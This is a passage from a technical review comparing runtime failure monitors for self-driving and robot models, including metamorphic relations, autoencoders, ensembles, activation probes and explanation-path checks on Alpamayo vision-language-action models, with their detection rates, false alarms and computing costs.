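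These limits apply to robots that lose only time when they fail, but a car crash does far more harm. Suppose one lap in a thousand ends in failure, and the monitor has the mirror relation's rates for Circuit-2, detecting 65% of failures and raising false alarms on 10% of normal laps. If every detected failure could be prevented, the car would make about 154 needless stops for each failure prevented, or about 307 if only half of the alarms came in time. Acting on the alarms would be worthwhile if preventing one failure mattered more than avoiding that many stops. That might be easy to justify for a collision with a pedestrian, but not for drifting onto an empty verge, especially if sudden stops cause accidents of their own.

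Whether an alarm comes in time also depends on the available response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned simulated robots to saved points in 66 failed attempts and tried again from there. In 14 of these, they found a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. When they also allowed a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. Similarly, an alarm that comes too late for a driver to take over might still be early enough for the car to brake.

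### Computing time and added relations

The rover's camera delivers an image every 0.1 seconds, so the monitor has to finish checking each image within that time. Ayerdi and colleagues ran each relation for a complete lap on the rover's computer, without a graphics processor. Four relations stayed within the limit, but the noise relation took 0.169 seconds per image on average. The average processor load, including the driving software, was 52–55% with any one of the five relations running.

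If the monitor applied the noise relation to every frame, it would fall steadily behind. After ten seconds, it would have finished 59 of 100 frames, and its newest score would be for an image more than four seconds old. The rover can leave the track within five seconds of a filter coming on, so the alarm could easily come too late. The detection rates for the noise relation don't reflect this delay because they come from recordings, where processing time made no difference.

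Ayerdi and colleagues blame their implementation, which creates a separate array of random numbers for each image and then combines the two. At the rover's resolution, the array has only 57,600 values, so a faster version should be possible. One option is to prepare a few noise patterns in advance and reuse them.

Each relation requires another run of the driving network, so one relation doubles the number of runs and five multiply it by six. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical computer that takes 20 milliseconds to run the network and 2 milliseconds to alter an image, and performs these steps one at a time.

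| Relations | Network runs per frame | Total time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 ms |
| 1 | 2 | 42 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 64 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 86 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 108 ms |
| 5 | 6 | 130 ms |

At ten frames a second, this computer could handle three relations. At 30 frames a second, it would have only 33 milliseconds per frame, too little for even one. A graphics processor can often run a network on several images at once, which would reduce the extra time but not the number of calculations.

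Checking fewer frames also saves time. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a different kind of monitor, reports about 100 milliseconds of extra computing per check in driving tests and suggests checking only once every ten control cycles. A metamorphic monitor could instead rotate through its relations, testing one per frame, so that each frame needs only one extra run.

But running the relations in turn delays the alarm. With three relations on the rover, each would produce a score only every 0.3 seconds, and MarMot's ten-score filter would cover three seconds instead of one. In the earlier example, the four scores needed to raise an alarm would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.4. Shortening the filter would reduce the delay but let through more brief spikes, and the designer would have to set the thresholds again.

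Adding relations can also add false alarms. In the simulator, a monitor that raised an alarm when any one of the mirror, contrast and noise relations was violated would flag two to four of the ten normal cases, depending on whether the mirror and contrast relations flagged the same ones. Without the mirror relation, it would flag two. On the rover, the mirror relation alone catches every failure from a faulty network, so for those faults the other two would add only computing time and possibly false alarms.

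## Comparison with other kinds of monitor

A metamorphic monitor compares one network's outputs on two versions of an image. Other monitors compare the image with a rebuilt copy, compare the outputs of several networks, or detect unusual activity inside the network. Ayerdi and colleagues tested three of these other monitors and their own five metamorphic relations on the same recordings. The best relation caught more failures from faulty networks than any of the three monitors, both on the rover and in the simulator. In simulated bad weather, however, one of the three caught every failure, while the best relation caught 54%.

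### Rebuilding the image

SelfOracle never runs the driving network. It uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary driving images, the autoencoder should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared error:

u = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)².

W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, x is a value in the camera image, and x′ is the matching value in the rebuilt image. *DeepGuard* (2021) describes another monitor that uses this kind of error.

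The formula averages over the whole image, so a small but important change has little effect on the score. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder is normally off by 0.1 at every pixel, which gives a score of 0.01. Fog that doubles every error raises the score to 0.04. A covered lane line that fills 1% of the image and causes an error of 0.8 there raises it only to about 0.016, although the missing line may affect the steering more.

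SelfOracle also can't detect a fault in the driving network until the car has drifted far enough for the camera's view to look unusual. It may miss failures in unfamiliar conditions too. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder may accurately reconstruct an image that the driving network handles badly.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues found that their monitor, SelfOracle, still performed well when predicting failures six seconds ahead. They warn that this may be partly due to their simulated tracks, where conditions grew steadily worse. SelfOracle also did better than DeepRoad's image check, which measures how far an image is from the training images. That check is separate from DeepRoad's metamorphic tests, so the comparison did not test metamorphic monitors.

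### Several networks, or one network many times

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Training starts from random values, so each network turns out slightly different. The networks should agree on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones. The score is the standard deviation of their outputs:

u = √[(1/M) × Σ (oᵢ − ō)²].

M is the number of networks, oᵢ is the output of network i, and ō is the average output. Suppose five networks return 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 on a clear bend. The average is 0.30 and the score is 0.014. If they return 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 in fog, the average is still 0.30, but the score rises to 0.122.

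An ensemble can't detect an error that all its networks share. For example, networks that learned from the same wrong labels may all predict the same wrong angle. A metamorphic relation could expose such an error if the error changes when the image is altered. A network that always steers straight ahead satisfies all five relations, but an ensemble could expose it unless the other networks also always steer straight ahead.

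Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, approximates an ensemble with a single network. It runs the network repeatedly on the same image, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off, and applies the same formula to the outputs. M is then the number of runs. It misses errors that persist whichever neurons are off. It also requires a network that can still drive with some neurons switched off. Grewal and colleagues discarded versions with dropout rates above 40% because they couldn't complete a lap.

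Ayerdi and colleagues used ten networks in their ensemble and 16 runs for MC dropout. For each driving network, they trained a separate version with dropout for the monitor to use. Unlike the metamorphic score, the dropout score therefore describes a similar network rather than the one that steered.

### Looking inside the network

An attention map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) treats an unusual map as a warning sign. A sound network should respond mainly to the lane lines, so a map that highlights the sky suggests a problem. An earlier study, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict the size of a steering network's errors. Its predictions were better when it learned from attention maps than from camera images.

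ThirdEye can react to a faulty network on a clear road, whereas SelfOracle can't do so until the car drifts. But ThirdEye's attention map shows only which parts of the image were relevant to the network's prediction. A network could respond to the correct lane line and still turn the wrong way, and its map might look normal.

Other monitors read the activations, which are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe is a small model trained to predict failure from these numbers, usually on examples labelled as failures or successes. A probe can't use information the network has already discarded. Ferreira and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on which layers to read, and that the best layers vary by dataset.

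### Results on the rover and in the simulator

The table shows the share of failures that each monitor caught. All the monitors used the same smoothing and the same rule for setting the threshold. Ayerdi and colleagues tried four autoencoder designs for SelfOracle and trained each ten times, so SelfOracle's figures are averages. The variational design did best in the simulator and the convolutional design on the rover.

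| Monitor | Rover, image corruption (Circuit-1 / Circuit-2) | Rover, faulty network (Circuit-1 / Circuit-2) | Simulator, bad weather | Simulator, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best relation in each test | 35% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 88% |
| SelfOracle, variational | 9% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17% / 27% | 12% / 9% | 18% | 48% |
| Ensemble | 31% / 37% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |
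| MC dropout | 0% / 0% | 50% / 33% | 17% | 46% |

For physical disturbances on the rover, the mirror relation caught 44% of the failures on one circuit and 56% on the other, while no competing monitor caught more than 18% on either.

The simulator's weather test suits SelfOracle because the bad weather lasts for the whole recording and the only normal driving is in sunshine. A monitor that raised an alarm on every foggy, rainy or snowy image would catch all 65 failures and wouldn't be penalised for alarms while the car was driving safely in those conditions. The variational autoencoder's 100% therefore shows that it recognises bad weather, but doesn't show that it can predict when bad weather will make the car crash. It also raised false alarms in an average of 17% of the normal cases, ranging from none to four out of ten depending on the training run.

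Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the variational design did so much worse on the rover because the images came from a real camera and because the anomalies were harsher and began suddenly. Another likely reason is that the autoencoder had not trained on the rover's test circuits, so its errors may have been high even on normal laps, which would raise the threshold. In the simulator, the normal driving came from a recording used in training, so the autoencoder should have rebuilt those images well. Some filters may also have reduced the error, because a blurred image has less detail to rebuild. On Circuit-1, the AUC-ROC for image corruption was only 0.256, so the failures usually scored lower than normal laps. The shorter failure recordings probably contributed to this low value.

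On the rover, all five relations caught more failures from faulty networks than any other kind of monitor. In the simulator, only the contrast relation caught more than the variational autoencoder, which caught 79%. The other four relations caught between 43% and 64%. In bad weather, the contrast relation caught only 17%. A designer limited to one monitor for the simulated car would probably do best with the variational autoencoder.

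These detection rates depend partly on the shared threshold rule. For image corruption on Circuit-2, the ensemble caught only 37% of the failures, but its AUC-ROC of 0.848 was higher than that of any relation. MC dropout caught none, but its AUC-ROC of 0.735 was about the same as the brightness relation's. Both monitors could have caught more failures with a lower threshold.

The ensemble was also better at avoiding false alarms from harmless image corruption. On Circuit-1, it caught 16 of 52 failures and raised no alarms in the 26 recordings where the rover stayed on the track. The mirror relation caught 18 failures but raised alarms in 13 of the harmless recordings. The ensemble is the better choice for this kind of anomaly on this circuit, even though it flagged two of the 30 normal laps. With faulty networks, however, the mirror relation separated failures from harmless drives perfectly,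 while the ensemble's AUC-ROC was 0.605 on one circuit and 0.659 on the other.

The relations also gave earlier warnings of failures caused by faulty networks on the rover. When Ayerdi and colleagues required earlier alarms, the results for SelfOracle and the ensemble declined steadily, while MarMot's barely changed. In simulated bad weather, however, the variational autoencoder was the best monitor when the alarm had to come more than two seconds before the failure.

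### Running time and processor load

SelfOracle's simplest autoencoder was the fastest monitor on the rover's computer, at 0.011 seconds per image, and the flip was the second fastest. MC dropout took 0.175 seconds and the ensemble slightly more than 0.1, so neither could keep up with ten frames a second. These times work out to roughly 0.01 seconds for each run of a driving network.

Average processor load was 74% with MC dropout, 52–55% with a relation or the variational autoencoder, and 40–45% with the ensemble. The ensemble's low load and long running time may mean that its networks ran one after another and left part of the processor idle. Memory use differed little between the monitors.

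One relation adds one run of the driving network, an ensemble of ten networks adds about nine, and 16 dropout runs add 16, so the computation each method adds would grow with a larger driving network. SelfOracle's computation would stay the same because it doesn't run the driving network. SelfOracle and the ensemble require training extra networks, while a relation requires no training.

Faster hardware can make ensembles practical. Grewal and colleagues timed their monitors on a desktop processor with 16 threads:

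| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| MC dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms |
| MC dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 ms |

ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles because it has to compute an attention map for each image. SelfOracle used 27.6 GB of memory, compared with 1.37 GB for the 50 networks. This was probably because of how the software loaded its data, since the rover's small computer could run the same kind of autoencoder.

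### Why two studies disagree about ensembles

Grewal and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the best monitors they tested. The table shows their average results for alarms within one, two and three seconds of a failure.

| Monitor | Moderate weather: detected / precision | Extreme weather: detected / precision | Faulty network: detected / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 92% / 96% | 100% / 42% | 95% / 100% |
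| Ensemble of 50 | 90% / 91% | 100% / 100% | 93% / 98% |
| MC dropout, 32 runs | 83% / 26% | 96% / 22% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 84% / 44% | 95% / 72% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 75% / 12% | 94% / 19% | 95% / 43% |

According to the summary of their paper, ensembles detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms. This holds for some tests, but 58% of the alarms from the small ensembles in extreme weather were false. Stocco and colleagues had reported that ThirdEye predicted 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds ahead. Its detection rate was also fairly high in these tests, but most of its alarms were false.

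Grewal and colleagues and the MarMot study both took their simulated drives from the ThirdEye project, including the same kinds of rain, fog and snow, but their results were very different. An ensemble of ten caught 92% of the failures in moderate weather in the Grewal study and 26% of the failures in bad weather in the MarMot study. For faulty networks, the figures were 95% and 22%. The counting rules can't explain the gap, because Grewal and colleagues used the stricter one, which ignores alarms that come too early.

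For faulty networks, the most likely explanation is the makeup of the ensembles. In the MarMot test, Ayerdi and colleagues trained all ten networks with the same mistake as the network that drove the car, so the ten could be wrong in the same way and still agree. Grewal and colleagues describe training only on good data, and they kept only networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track. In their test, these sound networks apparently judged images from a car steered by a faulty network. As the car wandered, the images became unusual and the sound networks disagreed.

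The threshold can't be the main cause. The MarMot study's ensemble had an AUC-ROC of 0.419 for faulty networks in the simulator, so no threshold would have separated those failures well from normal driving.

Which test is more realistic depends on the fault. If a shared dataset has wrong labels, every network in the ensemble will learn from them, as in the MarMot study. A software update that damages only the steering network may leave the others working correctly, but the car could then use those to steer.

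In bad weather, the MarMot study's ensemble had an AUC-ROC of 0.732, so a lower threshold could have caught more than 26% of the failures. Three differences in method probably matter:

- **Thresholds:** Grewal and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to scores from normal driving. They tried five confidence levels for each monitor and reported the level that gave the best results. Ayerdi and colleagues fixed their margin in advance.
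- **Smoothing:** Grewal and colleagues kept the highest score in each one-second window, while MarMot's filter spreads a brief spike over several frames.
- **Screening:** Ayerdi and colleagues don't mention testing each network in the ensemble before using it. If nine networks agree on a normal image and one differs by 0.30, the score is already 0.09. One poor network could therefore raise the threshold for the whole ensemble.

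Some of the ensembles' advantage in the later study may come from selection. Grewal and colleagues built 30 ensembles and reported the best three, but used only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They ranked monitors by the F₃ score, which gives much more weight to detection than to precision. The ensemble of ten scored 87 out of 100 in extreme weather despite its 42% precision. Still, ensembles did well at every confidence level, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole result.

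Neither study settles whether an ensemble is better than a metamorphic relation. Grewal and colleagues cite MarMot but didn't test it, and Ayerdi and colleagues used a threshold rule that may have been a poor fit for the ensemble.

### Monitors that read only state and outputs

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a monitor with access to a network's activations predicts failures better than one without, as many researchers assume. The test used two driving networks: LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A lane map counted as a failure if its lanes were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones, and a planned path did if it was on average more than 2 metres from a human driver's path.

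For each network, the team trained one monitor on the activations, one on information available outside the network, and one on both. For lane maps, the outside information was the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness. For planning, it was the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

| Information used | Lane maps, AUC-ROC | Planning, AUC-ROC |
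|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| State and outputs | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

Adding the activations gave no statistically clear improvement in either task, though they would have looked necessary if tested against only part of the outside information. Under a broader definition of planning failure that included collisions, the activations scored 0.844, ahead of the car's motion and command (0.753) and the planned path and command (0.815), but all the outside information together scored 0.900.

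The planning result could be circular, because the monitor uses the same path that defines the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore tested failures that depend on objects the monitor had no information about. For paths that touched the edge of the road, the outside information scored 0.818 and the activations 0.780. For paths that came within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the scores were almost equal, at 0.703 for the outside information and 0.705 for the activations.

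Some monitors scored highly because they recognised turns. When failure was defined as heading more than 10° away from the human driver's direction, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straights. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A steering monitor could also score well by recognising turns, since disagreement scores tend to be larger on bends.

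The audit also tested how well unfamiliarity predicts failure, which is the idea behind SelfOracle. It measured how unusual VAD's internal image features were compared with those from training. This measure predicted planning failures, including collisions, about as well as guessing, with an AUC-ROC of 0.500 for front-camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features. It did better on lane maps, with a best score of 0.729.

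The monitors were simple, and more complex ones might extract more information from the activations. The planned paths were also never used to steer a car, so the audit can't show how well any of these monitors would predict a real crash.

### Reading messages from several modules

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in the CARLA simulator. It reads the messages that Apollo's modules send to one another, which contain detected objects, their predicted movements, the car's planned path and its control commands. A small network uses the last ten frames of messages to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds.

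The team tested it with cars cutting in on a highway and at a junction without a protected turn. The table gives the share of unsafe frames that each monitor flagged with its threshold set to flag about 5% of safe frames. Time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are fixed rules that use the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles.

| Monitor | Highway: flagged / AUC-ROC | Junction: flagged / AUC-ROC |
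|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% / 0.711 | 21.6% / 0.663 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 31.8% / 0.688 | 26.9% / 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% / 0.782 | 52.5% / 0.903 |
| EvoEye's monitor | 47.0% / 0.872 | 76.3% / 0.965 |

When Cheng and colleagues required three alarms in a row, EvoEye's average warning time was 2.31 seconds on the highway and 2.48 seconds at the junction, compared with 1.10 and 1.67 seconds for SelfOracle. Each EvoEye check took 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But only about a fifth of EvoEye's highway alarms were correct, because unsafe frames were rare.

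The planned path and control commands alone gave AUC-ROCs of 0.854 and 0.936, not far below the full monitor's. But on the highway, a monitor using only these two signals was much worse at detecting the rare unsafe frames without raising many false alarms. Information about other road users therefore helped, but networks like DAVE-2 don't provide it because they output only a steering command.

EvoEye also searches the simulator for situations that its monitor misclassifies, then trains the monitor on them. This raised the share of unsafe highway frames the monitor flagged from 47.0% to 53.9%. Adding randomly chosen situations instead raised it to 51.2%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. At the junction, the search raised the share by only 1.3 percentage points.

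EvoEye learns from examples of failure. Its initial training included 33 collisions on the highway and 110 at the junction, and the tests used new versions of the same two situations, so the results don't show how it would handle a kind of failure that wasn't in its training. MarMot needs only normal laps, which is an advantage for a new car with no recorded failures.

### The baseline for a metamorphic monitor

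Neither 2026 study tested metamorphic relations. The audit supports black-box monitoring in general, since monitors without access to activations did about as well as those with it, or better. EvoEye's results also support it, because EvoEye reads the messages between modules rather than the activations inside them.

Both studies also set a higher standard for metamorphic monitors. MarMot uses only the difference between two outputs, not the car's speed, the steering command itself or how that command changes over time, all of which are available without running the network again. A network trained on random steering angles might steer jerkily, for example, and a monitor could detect this from the ordinary outputs. Ayerdi and colleagues didn't include such a monitor in their comparison, so it might also have detected some of the failures that the relations caught, with almost no extra computation.

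A metamorphic monitor should therefore have to outperform one that uses only the car's state and its recent outputs. Following the audit's method, a researcher could train that simpler monitor twice on the same recordings, with and without the disagreement score, and check whether the score improves its predictions. The rover recordings include 182 failures, which may be enough for a first attempt. Recordings that share a filter or a training mistake would all have to go in either the training set or the test set, because the monitor could otherwise learn to recognise that filter or mistake. Without recorded failures, a researcher could use normal laps and MarMot's own rule to set a threshold on how quickly the steering changes.

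The other baseline to include is a small ensemble that uses the same amount of computation. A second trained network adds one run, as does one relation. Comparing the mirror relation with a pair of networks would show whether flipping the image detects more faults than training another network. The pair would miss a fault caused by shared training data only if both networks had it.

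## Driving models that plan a path and explain it

MarMot compares two steering values. Some newer driving models plan several seconds of movement at a time and write a sentence explaining the plan. These are vision-language-action models, which take images and text as input and output movements for a car or robot. A metamorphic monitor can still run such a model on a source frame and an altered frame, but it then has two paths and two explanations to compare.

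Several studies from 2026 test NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, starting with the version introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). This version has 10 billion parameters and takes images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It first writes an explanation of what the car will do and why. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a component called the action expert then refines random numbers into values for acceleration and curvature, which software converts into a path. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the action expert reads the internal values the model stored while reasoning. Those values describe both the scene and the explanation, so the path can follow the explanation but doesn't have to.

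### The distance between two paths

Alpamayo R1 plans 64 positions, one every 0.1 seconds, covering 6.4 seconds in all. Suppose it plans to drive straight ahead at 10 metres per second on the source frame, and to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, on the altered frame. The distance between these two paths depends heavily on how the monitor measures it:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
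|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | Mean distance between positions at the same moment | 7.0 m |
| Final displacement | Distance between the last two positions | 20.5 m |
| Euclidean norm | Square root of the sum of the 64 squared distances | 74.7 m |

The norm also depends on how many positions the path contains. Planning a position every 0.05 seconds would raise the norm by about 40% without changing where the car goes.

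For the mirror relation, the monitor reverses the sideways coordinate of every position before comparing the paths. It must also mirror the model's other inputs by swapping the left and right cameras, reversing the record of past turns and changing "left" to "right" in the prompt. If it flipped only the images, even a sound model would receive contradictory inputs.

### Several acceptable paths, and random ones

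A car behind a stopped truck might safely pass it or wait. If the model plans to pass when given the original frame and to wait when given the altered one, the distance between the two paths is large, though both plans are acceptable.

One way round this is to compare the scores the model gives each option. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that scores thousands of possible paths. It groups 100 of them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. It then scales the five totals to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a direction's share. The entropy is 0 when one direction has all the score and 1.61 when the five are equal.

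They flagged a frame when the entropy passed 0.8. This caught 62.8% of the frames on which the planner failed, but overall accuracy was 73.6%. Flagging nothing would have scored 84.4%, because failures were uncommon. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 24%. The threshold also misses an even split between two directions, which has an entropy of only 0.69. A metamorphic monitor could instead compute the KL divergence between the five shares for the source frame and those for the altered frame.

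Alpamayo's predictions can also differ between runs on the same frame, because it picks its words partly at random and starts each path from random noise. If the paths from such runs are 2 metres apart on average, a distance of 2.2 metres between the paths for a source frame and its blurred copy is little evidence that the blur had an effect. The monitor can either use the same random numbers for both frames or run each frame several times and compare the spread of the results.

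### The Alpamayo R1 study

The largest test of this kind is *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), from NVIDIA. The researchers ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with each of eight changes applied to the images from all the cameras. They reset the random seed before each run, so every run began with the same sequence of random numbers. This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and altered runs.

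An explanation counted as changed if even one word differed. The paths were 21.8 metres apart on average in the 5,443 pairs where the explanation changed, and 4.1 metres apart in the other 10,525. The medians were 15.4 and 2.2 metres, so a few extreme cases don't account for the gap.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a changed explanation as an alarm and a path distance above 5 metres as an unsafe event. The table gives the alarm's results and the average error, which is the planned path's average displacement from the path the car actually took. The error on clean images was 2.00 metres.

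| Change to the images | Average error | Explanation changed | Paths over 5 m apart | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.744 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.717 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |
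| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.813 |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| All eight | – | 34.1% | 43.8% | 64.7% | 10.2% | 0.773 |

The alarm worked best with mild changes. Its precision was at least 79% throughout and reached 85% with the strongest noise. But 71% of the paths under that noise were more than 5 metres apart, so even an alarm on every frame would have had a precision of 71%.

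Exact matching would be a poor rule if the model often reworded the same plan. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed explanations altered an action word or an object, and that pure rewording was negligible. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" was replaced by an explanation that the car should keep to its lane because nothing needed attention. But a changed action word can be a synonym, so 98.9% is an upper limit on real changes of plan.

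They also tried a language model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The score correlated with path distance about as strongly as exact matching did (−0.54 and 0.53). They preferred exact matching because the similarity score could stay above 0.85 even when the plan switched from following a car to driving freely.

### What the 21.8 metres measures

Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the distance as a Euclidean norm over the path, so the 21.8 metres is not the typical gap between the two paths. If the norm covers all 64 positions, dividing it by 8 gives the typical gap at each position, which is about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

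The error figures confirm that the distance can't be an average per position. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between two paths can't exceed the sum of their average errors, which is about 4.1 metres here, but the mean distance over all pairs was 10.2 metres.

This makes the 5-metre limit for an unsafe event very strict. In the braking example, a difference of only 0.07 metres per second squared would reach the limit, even though the planned positions would be just 1.4 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 metres as enough to carry a car across several lanes, but for that the planned positions would have to be 5 metres apart sideways at a single moment.

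The distance also measures change rather than error. The strongest noise moved 71% of the paths by more than 5 metres, yet the average error rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, so many of the altered paths must have been about as good as the originals. In the darkened images, 39% of the explanations changed, but the average error rose by only 5 centimetres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj rightly argue that averages hide rare, dangerous errors, but the share of paths that moved doesn't show how many became dangerous.

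Even the small differences in error are uncertain. In a second set of runs, which compared the model with and without explanations, moderate noise gave a slightly lower error than clean images (1.97 versus 2.01 metres). Writing an explanation first reduced the error by about 12% on average in those runs.

The fixed seed may have created part of the link between explanations and paths. Alpamayo generates its explanation before it plans the path. If both steps draw random numbers from the same sequence, a longer or shorter explanation changes the action expert's starting noise, while an unchanged explanation keeps it the same. Some of the 21.8 metres could then be the ordinary difference between two random runs. This would help explain why the distance was 13.5 times as large for changed explanations as for unchanged ones in light fog, but only 2.7 times as large with the strongest noise. Resetting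 the seed just before the path stage would test this.

A monitor doesn't need the explanation to detect path changes, because it has already run the model on both frames and can measure the distance between the two paths directly. The explanation would be worth checking if it predicted errors or crashes better than that distance does, but the study didn't test this.

### From recorded scenes to a moving car

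Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they did not test a monitor that a car could use. They worked offline with altered recordings and always had a clean reference image, whereas a car in fog has only the foggy image. A metamorphic monitor in that car would have to alter an already foggy image, which the study doesn't cover. They propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small classifier to predict large path changes from the explanation text. They also list altering images during driving as future work.

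Each run took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Running the original and altered frames one after the other would take 16 to 30 seconds, so the car would finish the 6.4-second path before the two predictions could be compared. These times come from research software, so a faster version may be possible.

### Whether the path follows the explanation

If the explanation determined the path, a wrong explanation would be a strong warning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by rewriting the explanation before the model planned its path. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they also gave the model a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect. A monitor could use the same control to measure how much its scores depend on wording.

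Replacing Alpamayo R1's decision with a different one moved the path 0.48 metres more than the paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.24 metres. For the later Alpamayo 1.5, the figures were 0.64 and 3.28 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result for two driving models. Each planned nearly the same path whether it was told to brake hard, turn or accelerate, as long as it had its images or motion record. A degraded image may therefore change the explanation and the path separately.

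Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. This test may undercount matches because it measures left and right from the car's starting direction. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a plan to nudge left around a bin on a road that bends right. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the starting direction, although it had moved left within the lane, as stated.

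Yu and colleagues used such mismatches to trigger an alarm. Their monitor has a language model check whether the explanation, the planned path and the path's position in the lane agree, so it needs no altered frame. They first inspected 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly for describing something that wasn't there. Of the 100 remaining explanations, 26 didn't match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

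With the best of four language models, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The better of two versions of SelfOracle flagged three of the unsafe paths and 16 of the safe ones. The monitor also flagged seven of 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. It had some advantage in the comparison with SelfOracle because people had already removed the unreliable explanations, which would not be possible in a moving car.

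### Relations for robots that follow instructions

Researchers have also written metamorphic relations for robot arms that use vision-language-action models. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five models on simulated tasks such as picking up an apple. Three of their relations require the arm to follow nearly the same path:

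- replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick"
- adding an object 10 cm from the target
- slightly changing the light

The other two require the path to change. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the new path must differ from the old one. If the target moves by a distance m, the distance d between the paths must satisfy αm ≤ d ≤ βm. With α at 0.5 and β at 2, for example, moving the apple 10 cm should shift the path by 5 to 20 cm.

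Valle and colleagues compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. It is less suitable for cars because it ignores timing. If two cars follow the same path and stop at the same point, the distance is zero even if one brakes much later.

They made 9,320 pairs of runs and also checked whether the arm completed its task in each altered run. Their counts give the following rates:

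| Tolerance | Pairs that broke the relation | Failed altered runs flagged | Successful altered runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 48% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 25% | 33% | 18% |

The first column mostly reflects the choice of tolerances, which lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Some flagged successes had real faults, such as collisions or jerky movement, that the task check does not cover.

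Valle and colleagues used only source runs in which the arm completed its task, because they wanted to find faults that the task check misses. With a live monitor on a working robot, only the source run would move the arm, so most of these violations would be needless alarms. The study therefore can't show how well the relations predict failure. It does suggest that a fixed tolerance would raise many alarms, although small differences have more time to build up over a complete run than in a single plan.

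### Changing the weights instead of the image

An altered image may be a poor test if the change affects the right answer. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this problem by leaving the image alone and slightly changing the model. For a matrix W of the model's weights, they use

W′ = W + (σ/√n) ABᵀ,

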